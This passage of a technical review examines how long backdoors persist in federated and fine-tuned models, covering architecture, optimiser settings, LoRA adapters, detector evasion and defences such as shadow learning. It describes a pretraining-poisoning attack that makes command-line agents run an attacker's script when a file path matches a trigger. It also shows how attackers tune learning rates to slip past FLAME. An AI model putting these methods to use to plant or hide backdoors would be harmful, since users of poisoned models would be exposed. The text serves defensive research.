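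The very short lifespans on ResNet34 are also ambiguous. A backdoor that lasts seven rounds may have faded quickly from a high ASR, or it may have been barely above the threshold when the attack ended. In the second case, the deeper network would have helped the defender by making the backdoor harder to plant, rather than by forgetting it faster.

### Why size could work in either direction

Spare capacity should help a backdoor survive, because unrelated gradients tend to overlap less when there are more weights. For two random directions in a space of $n$ weights, the typical size of the cosine similarity is

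$$|\cos\theta| \sim \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is about 0.0019 for ResNet20's 270,000 weights and 0.0002 for VGG17's 20 million. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real gradients are far from random and most of their length usually lies in a small share of the weights. But they illustrate how a larger network could store a backdoor where benign training rarely disturbs it.

Depth can have the opposite effect, because a trigger's signal has to pass through more layers that ordinary inputs also use. The earlier example with one hidden unit had a single shared weight. Suppose the signal instead passes through $D$ shared weights in a row, all starting at 1, and the trigger again adds 2 to the output. Benign training lowers the output for ordinary inputs from 1 to 0.8 as before, but now spreads the change evenly over the $D$ shared weights and the ordinary feature's own weight. The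 trigger's effect becomes

$$2 \times 0.8^{D/(D+1)}$$

With one shared weight, the trigger's effect falls by 11%, to 1.79. With nine, it falls by 18%, to 1.64. The loss never exceeds 20% however many layers are added, so depth has only a modest effect in this simple chain. In a real network, benign training can also change several layers in ways that cancel out for ordinary inputs but not for triggered ones, and each extra layer adds opportunities for this. That could be why the ordinary backdoor and Neurotoxin did so badly on ResNet34.

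The connections between layers also matter. If each of ten layers passes on 80% of a trigger's signal, only about 11% gets through. ResNets have *skip connections*, which add a block's input to its output, so part of the signal can bypass the block's layers at full strength.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, examined whether such differences affect attacks. They define the response of layer $l$ to a trigger $\delta$ as

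$$R_l(\delta) = \left\|\frac{\partial f^{(l)}(x+\delta)}{\partial \delta}\right\|$$

where $f^{(l)}$ is the layer's output. In other words, $R_l$ measures how much the output changes when the trigger changes slightly. A weighted sum over all layers gives the network's overall response. The researchers then divided the response to a fractal trigger, which repeats a pattern at several scales, by the response to an ordinary fixed one. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between this ratio and ASR was 0.91, although they compared only a handful of architectures.

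The fractal attack needed a poisoning ratio of 5% to reach an attack success rate of 85% on ResNet-18 and on DenseNet-121, whose layers reuse the outputs of many earlier layers. It needed about 12% on ViT-Base, a vision transformer. Wang and colleagues think the transformer's attention weakens local patterns such as triggers because it combines information from all parts of an input. VGG-16, which has no skip connections, also learned the trigger less readily than the ResNet.

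These results concern whether a backdoor can be planted, not how long it survives. VGG-16 resisted the fractal trigger, but the similar VGG17 kept the FCBA backdoor longest in Lachnit and Karame's tests. The fractal results also call for caution because the paper's conclusion describes an attack with a different name and a different kind of trigger from the one in its experiments.

### Width and depth in continual learning

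Research on continual learning separates the effects of width and depth more clearly. It measures forgetting as the loss of accuracy on earlier, honest tasks. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) found that increasing width, the number of units in each layer, reduced forgetting by a surprisingly large amount. They considered several explanations, including more nearly orthogonal gradients and *lazy training*, in which the weights barely move from their starting values.

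The weights of a wide network can move less to produce the same change in output. Suppose 100 equally active units feed into an output that has to rise by 1. If each output weight rises by 0.01, the total distance moved is 0.1 by Pythagoras' theorem. With 400 units, each weight rises by only 0.0025, and the total distance is 0.05. Smaller movements are less likely to damage what the network has already learned, whether that is an honest task or a backdoor.

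*Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (2022) found that widening a network reduced forgetting in every architecture tested. But deepening simple fully connected networks from two layers to eight increased forgetting and lowered average accuracy, while making the networks only marginally better at learning each new task. The study also found that global average pooling, which reduces each of a network's feature maps to a single number, made continual learning worse. ResNets normally include this step and the original VGG design does not, so this difference is another possible reason why VGG17 kept its backdoor.

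Distinguishing depth from width makes the two federated results easier to reconcile. ResNet34 is deeper than ResNet18 but no wider, and most backdoors faded faster on it. VGG17 has much wider layers than ResNet20, and it kept its backdoor longer. I would still not treat width as an established explanation, because later work found limits to its effect.

*On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (Guha and Lakshman, 2024) develops a theory for networks of finite width, which confirms that wider networks forget less but predicts that each further increase in width helps less than the one before. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that forgetting did not decrease with width when networks were trained to convergence on each task. The weights still moved far relative to their size, even in networks wider than those used in practice.

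The two findings are compatible if width helps mainly when training stops early. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) supports this reading. It finds that width helps under early stopping in the *kernel regime*, where a network is so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model. Width may therefore protect a backdoor less than the first studies suggested if the defender keeps training for hundreds of rounds. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the models in those studies switched to a new task, while a federated model usually continues with the same one.

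Small networks can also retain a backdoor for a long time. Zhang and colleagues planted an edge-case backdoor in LeNet, a small network, by labelling handwritten sevens from a Swedish dataset as ones. With the Neurotoxin attack, backdoor accuracy stayed above the threshold used to measure lifespan for thousands of rounds. Benign clients probably had few sevens written in that style, which seems to have mattered more than the network's limited capacity.

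### Language models

Evidence from federated language models suggests that larger models keep backdoors longer. Zhang and colleagues planted the same ordinary backdoors in their LSTM and in GPT-2, a transformer with about 120 million weights. After a 40-round attack, backdoor accuracy stayed much higher in GPT-2, and they concluded that backdoors are harder to erase from large-capacity models. GPT-2 was also so easy to backdoor that Neurotoxin offered little improvement over the ordinary attack.

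However, the attack began in round 2,000 for the LSTM and in round 0 for GPT-2. When its attack began, GPT-2 already predicted 28.7% of next words correctly, compared with 16.7% for the LSTM. Such high accuracy in round 0 means that GPT-2 had already learned from other text, a stage called *pretraining*. Its main-task accuracy had risen only to 30.6% by the time its backdoor fell below the threshold. Benign training may not have disturbed the backdoor because a pretrained model, whatever its size, needed little further change.

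Both attacks in Choe and colleagues' SDBA experiments began after convergence, which avoids the difference in training stage. Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted more than six times as long in GPT-2 as in the LSTM, even though the attack on GPT-2 was much shorter. This makes the GPT-2 result more convincing, but the two models are very different kinds of network, so size may not be the cause.

A cleaner comparison of sizes comes from centralised training, where one developer trains the whole model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models of three sizes, all with the Qwen3 design. They mixed in poisoned documents as 0.1% of the pretraining text. These documents described, in ordinary prose, file paths containing the word "anthropic" as calling for a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. They then turned the models into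 command-line assistants using only clean data. This *post-training* consisted of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

Each model made 32 attempts at every triggered request. The table shows how often a single attempt contained the malicious command and how often at least one of the 32 did.

| Model size (parameters) | At least 1 of 32, after supervised fine-tuning | At least 1 of 32, after all post-training | Single attempt, after all post-training |
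|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.0% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The rate of about 92% for the largest model therefore applies to an attacker who gets many attempts. The 50.9% rate for a single attempt is closer to how federated studies measure ASR. Success rose with model size on both measures. It also rose with size when the trigger was a rare string of characters instead of a file path, but with that trigger the largest model reached only 10.5% in 32 attempts. Each figure is an average of three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the final rate over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

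These numbers measure more than forgetting. In the largest model, the success rate over 32 attempts rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, because the pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests. The remaining stages changed the rate very little at any model size. Most of the difference between the models therefore existed by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and the experiment gives little evidence that larger models lose a backdoor more slowly after that. The later stages were also a mild test, since the reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks.

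Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Larger models may also learn backdoors more thoroughly. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) found that larger models were easier to poison, in experiments with up to 30 million parameters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), success depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples, even as the models and their datasets grew, so a large model doesn't seem to dilute a fixed amount of poison.

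The form of the poison mattered even more than model size in Hu and colleagues' experiment. When the poisoned documents were sample conversations demonstrating the malicious behaviour, the final rate for the largest model was 3.2% instead of 92.7%, a difference that a defender could not have predicted from model size alone.

Many federations fine-tune a model that someone else has pretrained. If that model already contains a backdoor, honest clients' training may not remove it. Excluding a client wouldn't help either, because no client introduced the backdoor.

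Hu and colleagues' experiment is much weaker evidence about a backdoor that a client plants during federated fine-tuning. Their main runs spread about 100 million poisoned tokens (words or pieces of words) throughout pretraining, whereas a malicious client may have only a few dozen rounds. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests whether backdoors survive successive rounds of clean fine-tuning, but its attacker also poisons the model before its release.

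### Low-rank adapters

Federated clients often can't afford to train every weight of a large language model. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) leaves the original weights $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, $B$ and $A$ together contain 262,144, or 1.6% as many. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of this rank on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which has about 6.7 billion weights. The clients trained only 16.8 million adapter weights, fewer than VGG17 has. The total size of a model is therefore a poor guide to how much capacity a malicious client has for a backdoor.

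Even the limited capacity of a LoRA adapter is enough to hold a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that poisoned training data could reliably backdoor LoRA adapters outside federated learning. Chen and colleagues did the same in a federation of ten clients, up to four of them malicious. They tried several attacks on three models of about seven billion parameters each. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) under plain averaging for two attacks that make a model respond with negative sentiment when the trigger is present.

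| Attack | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 70.7% | 51.5% | 31.8% |
| VPI | 81.0% | 18.0% | 38.4% |

The models are nearly the same size, yet ASR differed by a factor of more than four in the VPI attack, and Qwen and Mistral swapped order between the two attacks. Differences this large between model families could easily mask an effect of size or be mistaken for one. The malicious clients sent poisoned updates from the first round onwards, so these figures again measure how well the attack was planted rather than how well it survived.

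Adapters could make a backdoor either easier or harder to erase. All clients train the same small set of weights, so benign updates may overwrite a backdoor more often than they would in the full model. But the frozen weights already handle most of the task, so benign updates may be small once the adapters work well, leaving the backdoor in place. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to plant the same backdoor in adapters and in a fully trained model, exclude the malicious client, and compare how long the backdoor lasts when benign clients train each at a suitable learning rate.

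## How the optimiser and training settings change forgetting

The server in a federation usually decides how its clients train, giving them all the same learning rate, batch size and number of *local epochs*, which are passes through a client's own data in each round. A malicious client can ignore these settings, but once the server has excluded it, only clients that follow them remain. In one comparison by Lachnit and Karame, the same backdoor attack lasted 14 rounds when benign clients used one set of settings and at least 1,000 when they used another.

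### A learning rate that dropped when the attack began

Lachnit and Karame reviewed 15 published attacks and found that researchers had mostly chosen the benign clients' settings ad hoc. In the A3FL experiments, the benign learning rate was about 0.02 in round 1,500 and then declined slowly. When the attack began, the rate dropped abruptly to 0.002 and stayed there.

Rerunning the attack with the benign clients' learning rate held constant at 0.02, and nothing else changed, shortened the backdoor's 50% lifespan by up to 78.95% and lowered its average attack success rate after the attack by about 42%. But main-task accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%.

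The Neurotoxin schedule probably helped the attacker even more. Lachnit and Karame list a benign learning rate for CIFAR-10 that falls steadily to a minimum of 0.0001 just before round 2,000. The attack described earlier ran for 250 rounds from round 1,800. If it used this schedule, benign clients were training at a thousandth of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' rate by the time the attacker left. This low rate may have contributed a good deal to the lifespans of 116 and 279 rounds.

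### Why larger benign steps should help

Lachnit and Karame model a federation as two groups that pull the global model in different directions. Let $q$ be the malicious share of clients, $\eta$ the benign learning rate and $\beta\eta$ the malicious one. With one training step per round, the model moves to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - (1-q)\,\eta\, g_{ben} - q\,\beta\,\eta\, g_{bd}$$

If the two gradients are equally long and exactly opposed, the combined step follows the attacker's gradient when $q\beta > 1-q$. With 10% malicious clients, $\beta$ has to exceed 9. Exclusion sets $q$ to zero and leaves only the benign step. A higher $\eta$ then erases the backdoor faster wherever the two gradients conflict.

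This argument has a gap while the attacker is still present. The benign rate $\eta$ cancels out of the winning condition, so an attacker who raises its own rate in proportion should lose nothing. Lachnit and Karame argue that high rates also help the network learn more general features, which makes it harder to backdoor. They tested this on a tiny network that decided which of two numbers was larger. Higher benign rates weakened the backdoor, and beyond a certain point the attacker gained little by raising its own rate.

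This small example favours the defender. The backdoor reverses the right answer for some ordinary pairs of numbers, so benign data contradict it directly. The example can't show whether a high learning rate would erase a trigger that never appears in benign data.

### What each setting did

The main experiments used ResNet20 and the same schedule as the comparison of architectures, with 4,000 rounds of benign training after the attack. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious. Lachnit and Karame tried several malicious settings against each benign one. The table shows how much each change shortened the longest lifespan any of those malicious settings achieved. DarkFed is an attack in which clients with no real data for the task use synthetic images instead.

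| Change in benign setting | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA | Cost in main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 0.05 to 0.5 | 87% | 100% | 97% | 100% | Little up to a rate of 0.2 |
| Local epochs, 2 to 20 | Over 91% | Over 91% | Over 91% | Over 91% | Under 3 points (FCBA up to 6.3) |
| Batch size, 128 to 32 | Over 70% | Over 70% | Over 70% | Over 70% | Under 1 point (FCBA gained) |
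| Weight decay, 0.0001 to 0.001 | 96% | 70% | 100% | 62% | Up to 2.4 points (FCBA up to 6.2) |
| Momentum, 0.8 to 0.99 | 47% | 73% | 63% | 85% | Up to 24.8 points |

Benign clients also used these settings during the attack, so some of the cuts in lifespan come from planting a weaker backdoor. Raising local epochs from 2 to 20 lowered Chameleon's highest ASR during the attack by 62 points, so its backdoor was already much weaker when the attacker left. A3FL's response to the learning rate is better evidence about forgetting, because its highest ASR during the attack fell by only 4 points while its lifespan fell by 87%.

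The number of local epochs and the batch size both affect how many steps a client takes per round. A client with 500 images takes 14 steps per round with batches of 64 and two epochs, and 140 steps with 20 epochs. Smaller batches also make each step noisier, because each step averages over fewer examples. A backdoor that lasts fewer rounds with more epochs or smaller batches hasn't necessarily faded after less training, because each round contains more steps.

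*Momentum* carries part of each step over into the next. If all the gradients are the same, raising momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 eventually makes each step 20 times larger. But in Lachnit and Karame's equations, clients start every round with no accumulated momentum, so the same increase only about doubles the total distance moved over 14 steps with identical gradients. This may be why momentum shortened lifespans less than the learning rate did.

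Weight decay had a fairly small effect on ASR during the attack but a large one on lifespan. With the default settings, a weight that received no updates from the data would still shrink by about 88% over the 4,000 rounds at a weight decay of 0.001, but by only about 19% at 0.0001. These rough estimates treat the weight in isolation.

Lachnit and Karame also fitted a regression to the results from all the attacks. Batch size had the strongest association with lifespan, followed by weight decay, local epochs and learning rate. Momentum had no statistically significant effect. Together, the five settings explained only about 17% of the variation in lifespan, so a server can't use them to predict how long a particular backdoor will last.

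### Tuned settings against an adaptive attacker

Lachnit and Karame searched 24 combinations of settings for high main-task accuracy and low ASR. They recommend a learning rate of 0.15 that falls by 0.1% per round, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005, ten local epochs and batches of 32. They then let the attacker optimise its own settings in response. Each attack lasted 100 rounds and was followed by 1,000 rounds of benign training. The table compares the published settings with the tuned ones when the server used no other defence.

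| Attack | Lifespan, original | Lifespan, tuned | Accuracy after attack, original | Accuracy after attack, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 1,000 | 14 | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| Chameleon | 312 | 0 | 90.5% | 86.9% |
| DarkFed | 0 | 0 | 85.1% | 86.9% |
| FCBA | 237 | 0 | 83.5% | 71.0% |

A3FL's lifespan fell by 98.6%, while main-task accuracy was 2.9 points lower during the attack and barely lower afterwards. The true reduction in lifespan may be larger, because the original backdoor was still working when the experiment ended.

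However, much of the improvement comes from replacing the original A3FL settings, which trained benign clients unusually slowly. Those clients used a learning rate of 0.002 after the attack, whereas the tuned rate was still about 0.05 at that point. With the tuned settings, a client with 500 images also took about ten times as many steps per round.

A more serious problem arose under the FCBA attack. With the tuned settings and no other defence, the backdoor failed, but the model's accuracy averaged 11.6% during the attack, barely better than guessing. Lachnit and Karame attribute this to the attack's scaled-up updates, which can make training diverge. Accuracy stayed at about 85% when the server also used FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously similar.

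The tuned settings also require more work from clients. Lachnit and Karame argue that the total work rises little or not at all, because the model reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247. But each of those rounds included ten passes through the data instead of two. That makes 1,640 passes instead of 494, or about 3.3 times as many, which matters if the clients are phones.

The adaptive attacker's goal was also limited. It chose its settings to maximise ASR during the attack, but an attacker who expected to be excluded would try to maximise ASR after exclusion. The experiment doesn't show how well the tuned settings would work against that kind of attacker.

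IBA, an attack that generates a different trigger for every image, resisted these changes almost completely. At every benign learning rate, at least one malicious learning rate gave it a lifespan of the full 4,000 rounds. Lachnit and Karame think IBA's triggers can fool even a model without a backdoor more than half the time, and SPA's triggers may also fool such a model.

High learning rates may also reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered main-task accuracy by up to 20.8 points. All of these experiments used image classifiers, so the recommended values may not suit language models.

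### Raising the learning rate after poisoning stops

Lachnit and Karame chose the benign settings before training began. A server could instead raise the learning rate after excluding a client. Doing so to remove the backdoor counts as active unlearning, but it still shows how the rate affects forgetting. Two earlier studies tried raising the rate on models trained by a single owner.

Li and colleagues updated their image classifiers up to 15 times, with five passes through new clean data at each update. They counted how many updates a backdoor survived with an attack success rate above 50%. As they raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5, that number fell to zero for all three attacks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 92% to 60%.

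They avoided most of this damage by raising the learning rate steadily from zero to 0.5 within each update and then lowering it back to zero. One such update removed most backdoors, and CIFAR-10 accuracy was still 91% after 15 updates. The high rate seems to move the model away from its backdoored weights, and the lower rate then lets it settle into weights that suit the main task.

In the same experiments, at an ordinary learning rate, backdoors faded faster when the images changed more between updates. They lasted longer when the trigger was more visible, and usually when the attacker had poisoned several updates. Backdoors planted during the original training also tended to outlast those planted in a single later update. The original training was much longer, so this fits the federated results on attack length.

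*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) used a similar schedule, in which the learning rate repeatedly rose to 0.1 and fell to 0.0003. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 models had a backdoor triggered by a faint image blended into the picture. Fine-tuning at the original training rate left the model's ASR at 97.8% after 100 passes through the clean data. The varying rate reduced ASR to about 8%, with 93.7% accuracy.

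This worked less well with little data. When Sha and colleagues used only a tenth of the clean images, the same backdoor kept an ASR of 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 removed almost all the backdoors they tested, but lowered this model's accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. A federation with few remaining clients could face the same trade-off.

Training at a high learning rate doesn't necessarily remove every trace of a backdoor. After Sha and colleagues reduced another backdoor's ASR from 95.4% to 7.3%, an attacker needed only two passes through poisoned data to restore it to 93.5%, compared with seven to reach a similar ASR in a clean model. French's review described this faster relearning as "savings".

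### Why the learning rate did not matter for memorised images

Jagielski and colleagues seem to contradict all this. They varied the learning rate and momentum of an ImageNet classifier and found that neither significantly affected how quickly it forgot individual training examples.

They attribute this to every example having the same learning rate. At a lower rate, an example changes the model less, and later examples erase that change more slowly. In their averaging model, these two effects nearly cancel at small rates. After 100 steps, halving the rate from 0.001 to 0.0005 makes the two training runs only about 11% easier to tell apart by their measure.

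The learning rate did matter when it changed during training. Jagielski and colleagues cut it to a tenth in epoch 60, and the model forgot examples from just before the cut much more slowly. Those examples had changed the weights at the old rate, but later examples could counteract those changes only at the lower rate.

The A3FL rerun also changed the ratio between the benign and malicious clients' learning rates. Under the original schedule, both were 0.002 during the attack. Under the constant schedule, the benign rate was ten times the malicious rate, and the backdoor faded much sooner.

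The balance can't be the whole explanation, because Lachnit and Karame found that higher benign rates shortened lifespans even when the attacker could raise its own rate. Unlike an image that appears in training only a few times, a backdoor can be trained until it works, and ASR cannot exceed 100%. Raising every client's rate may therefore do little to strengthen a backdoor that already works, but it still speeds up the benign training that removes it.

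The two studies also differ in that one measured traces of an example and the other measured a working behaviour. Their results for momentum conflict less, because Lachnit and Karame's regression showed no significant effect either.

The timing of an exclusion can matter as much as the learning rate, because many training schedules lower the rate over time. A backdoor planted just before a large cut in the rate may last much longer than one planted well before it.

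A gradual decline in the learning rate can also stop forgetting before it is complete. In Lachnit and Karame's default schedule, the learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.1% per round, so the learning rates after round 1,200 add up to only about 30, however long training continues. In the earlier linear model with 20 steps per round, if one benign example in a thousand contained the trigger with a correct label, the trigger weight would never fall below about 55% of its value at round 1,200.

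### Adam and momentum on the server

All the federated experiments above used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), usually with momentum on the clients. Many models, especially language models, are trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. None of these studies directly compares SGD, Adam and server-side momentum on the same federated backdoor. Jagielski and colleagues saw forgetting in a speech model trained with Adam, but they didn't train the same model with SGD.

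In theory, Adam could speed up forgetting. It divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so even weights with small gradients take sizeable steps. Adam might therefore change the weights that hold Neurotoxin's backdoor more than SGD does.

How the training software applies weight decay could also make a large difference. If it adds the decay to the gradient, Adam scales up even a tiny decay to a full step. In the linear model, a trigger weight of 1 that no benign data affected would reach zero in about 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. AdamW, a common variant, applies weight decay separately and would shrink the same weight very slowly. These predictions come from a model with a single trigger weight, and real networks may behave differently.

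Server-side momentum creates a problem of its own. The server keeps a running total of past updates and adds it to the model in every round:

$$u_t = \mu\, u_{t-1} + \Delta_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + u_t$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the average client update in round $t$. Excluding a client doesn't remove its earlier updates from $u$. With $\mu = 0.9$, a malicious update that moved a weight by 0.080 in the attacker's last round would move it by another 0.072 in the next round, 0.065 in the round after that, and 0.72 in total after the exclusion. Benign updates may counteract this, but a server that uses momentum should reset $u$ when it excludes a client.

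### Training methods that resist forgetting

Methods that help a model keep what it has learned may also preserve a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tested this with P-Trojan, an attack that chooses trigger words so that the backdoor's gradient points in a similar direction to the clean task's.

The researchers planted the backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. They fine-tuned the model on clean reviews, then on programming and mathematics. The table compares three ways of doing the last step. Replay mixes clean reviews into the new training data, and freezing keeps some of the model's weights fixed.

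| Last stage of fine-tuning | Backdoor ASR | Sentiment accuracy | Programming accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
| All weights, with replay | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

Both methods preserved the backdoor along with the sentiment task, but replay did not protect every backdoor. In other models, two backdoors whose triggers were optimised only to make the attack succeed still had ASRs of 91% and 77% after training on the clean reviews. Their ASRs fell to 15% and 29% after the last stage with replay. Replay therefore seems to preserve a backdoor mainly when training on the old task reinforces it, as P-Trojan is designed to ensure.

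Some federated methods aim to reduce the loss of accuracy between rounds that very uneven data cause. Aljahdali, Abdelmoniem and colleagues (2024), in *Flashback*, reduce this loss with *distillation*, which trains a new model partly to imitate an older one. In its standard form, the loss is

$$L = (1-a)\,L_{label} + a\,\text{KL}(\text{old outputs},\, \text{new outputs})$$

where $L_{label}$ measures errors on the correct labels and $a$ sets how much the imitation counts. Flashback adjusts the imitation for each class, so that a client relies more on the global model for classes that are rare in its own data. The server also distils knowledge from the clients' models and the previous global model, using a small public dataset.

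After an exclusion, the older model that clients imitate still contains the backdoor. Suppose it gives a car with racing stripes a 90% probability of being a bird and 10% of being a car. If a benign client has such a picture, correctly labelled "car", then with $a = 0.7$ the loss on it is lowest when the new model gives "bird" a probability of 63%, so the backdoor still works. With ordinary training, the loss would be lowest when the model gives "car" a probability of 100%.

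Distillation should protect an artificial trigger less directly, because benign clients have no pictures containing it. It could still slow forgetting by discouraging changes to the weights. FedNTD, another federated method, distils only the model's predictions for the incorrect classes. This would let "car" become the top prediction but might keep "bird" second, which would help an attacker who returned. These effects on backdoors are inferred from how the methods work and have not been shown by experiment.

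FedProx, a simpler method, penalises clients for moving far from the current global model. In Dai and Li's CIFAR-100 experiments, backdoors lasted longer with FedProx than with ordinary averaging in five of six comparisons. Those lifespans are too uncertain to be conclusive, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that keeping clients close to the global model also helps preserve its backdoor.

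## When exclusion is late, incomplete or wrong

Passive forgetting starts only when poisoned updates stop, whatever the training settings, because each poisoned update reinforces the backdoor. The backdoor lifespans measured so far all start from the attacker's last update, whose timing the researchers knew because they had scheduled it. A real server has to identify the attackers, and it may do so late, miss some of them or exclude the wrong clients.

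### How servers choose whom to suspect

Many detectors compare clients' updates. Multi-Krum scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours and keeps those with the lowest scores. FLAME clusters the updates and discards the outliers. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) describes FLDetector as looking for clients whose models are inconsistent from round to round.

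Other detectors test how a client's model behaves. *BackdoorIndicator*, by Li and Dai, uses the observation that planting a second backdoor with the same target label helps preserve the first. Before sending out the global model, the server trains it on an extra task built from unrelated images. If a returned model still performs this task unusually well, the client has probably been training a backdoor.

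Li and Dai showed that an attacker can easily evade a detector that only compares updates. They tested one such detector, FLAME, on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and strongly non-IID data (α = 0.2). Benign clients used a learning rate of 0.05, and the attacker varied its own.

| Attacker's learning rate | Backdoor accuracy | Benign updates flagged | Poisoned updates caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 13% | 34% | All |
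| 0.04 | 91% | 40% | 39% |
| 0.025 | 88% | 44% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 83% | 44% | None |

FLAME only drops a flagged update from the current round, so a false alarm does little harm. Permanent exclusion based on the same flags would remove honest clients about as soon as the attacker. If a server barred any client after three flags in a row, and flags were independent, an average honest client would last about 24 turns and the attacker about 26, at an attacker learning rate of 0.04. In practice, flags would not be independent, because FLAME would repeatedly flag the same honest clients, those with unusual data.

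Some detectors also rely on no attack having succeeded yet. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) learns what normal updates look like during opening rounds assumed to be free of attackers. *Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) looks for triggers that the new global model has learned and the previous one had not. If the previous model already contains the backdoor, the trigger is no longer new and the test may miss it.

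### When the server cannot see individual updates

Secure aggregation can make exclusion impossible because it hides individual updates from the server. Each client adds a random mask to its update before sending it, and the masks cancel when the server adds the masked updates together. For example, three clients might have updates of +0.02, −0.01 and +0.40, and masks of 3.1, −5.4 and 2.3, which sum to zero. The server receives 3.12, −5.41 and 2.70, which add up to the correct total of 0.41. The largest number it received came from the first client, but the third contributed almost all of the total. Real protocols, such as the one that *DisAgg* (2026) outlines, use modular arithmetic, so a masked update looks completely random.

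Individual updates are deliberately hidden from the server because they can leak private data. *CQSA* (2026) points out that hiding them also limits the server's ability to detect malicious clients. The server can still bar a client on outside evidence, such as a report of a stolen device, but it can't find suspects by inspecting their updates.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) partly solves this problem. Clients test each new global model on their own data and report the loss. The server uses these reports to adjust the reputations of the clients that took part in the previous round, then picks clients with high reputations. This method doesn't need individual updates, but it's poorly suited to backdoors, which barely change the loss on clean data. *RAB²-DEF* (2024) raises this objection to performance-based defences in general.

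### The cost of a delay

Detectors that rely on a client's history need time to collect it. The version of FLDetector in *FedSECA* (2024) averages its suspicion scores over a window of ten updates. Collecting ten updates from a client takes ten rounds if every client trains in every round, but about 1,000 if the server picks that client once every 100 rounds on average. At that rate, even a rule based on three flags needs about 300 rounds.

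When an attacker is excluded late, the backdoor works while the attacker remains and also lasts longer after the exclusion. In Zhang and colleagues' shortest Reddit experiment, a 40-round attack, the ordinary backdoor stayed above the 50% threshold until 51 rounds after the attack began. With the same phrases and a 100-round attack, it stayed above the threshold until round 155, so stopping the attacker 60 rounds later kept the backdoor working for 104 rounds longer.

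An attacker can also delay detection by poisoning only occasionally. In a four-client test in *STAIN-FL*, an intermittent attack lowered clean accuracy less than a continuous one, and its backdoor took 250 rounds to settle below 25% accuracy, compared with 53 for the continuous attack. But Zhang and colleagues found that taking part every other round shortened the backdoor's life, so occasional poisoning doesn't reliably make a backdoor last longer.

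### Small errors that add up

A filter that catches most poisoned updates may still fail if training continues long enough. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, call this *backdoor leakage*. They trained a classifier on handwritten characters from EMNIST for 12,000 rounds, with 3% of each round's clients malicious. The attack success rate eventually approached 100% under every existing defence they tried, including Multi-Krum, FLAME and FoolsGold. *Defending the Edge* (2025) also warns that rare detection errors can accumulate in this way.

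These defences filtered or weakened updates round by round, and the simulated attacker could corrupt different clients each time. Permanent exclusion should work better against a fixed group of attackers, because each correct detection leaves fewer of them. It would not help against attackers that the detector never catches, and neither would retraining from scratch, since they would also take part in the new run.

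Wang and colleagues' remedy, *shadow learning*, relies on the main task being learned faster than the backdoor when attackers are few. With 3% malicious clients, the EMNIST model reached 99% accuracy while ASR was still at most 1%. With 25%, the model learned the backdoor first. The method therefore filters out suspected attackers to reduce their share, then stops training early:

1. The server trains a *backbone* model on every client's updates and accepts that it will contain a backdoor.
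2. Once the backbone has learned the attacker's target class, the server starts a *shadow* model from random weights. Clients send the average internal representation of their images in that class, and the server filters out the outliers.
3. The server trains the shadow model on the remaining clients and stops when its accuracy on the target class levels off. It starts a new shadow model if the data for that class change.
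4. When someone uses the system, the backbone answers first. If it predicts the target class, the shadow model makes the final decision.

The next table compares ASR under shadow learning with the lowest ASR that any competing defence achieved after 1,200 rounds.

| Data | Malicious clients | Best competing defence | Shadow learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, similar clients | 15% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
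| EMNIST, similar clients | 45% | 98.8% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15% | 75.8% | 1.4% |
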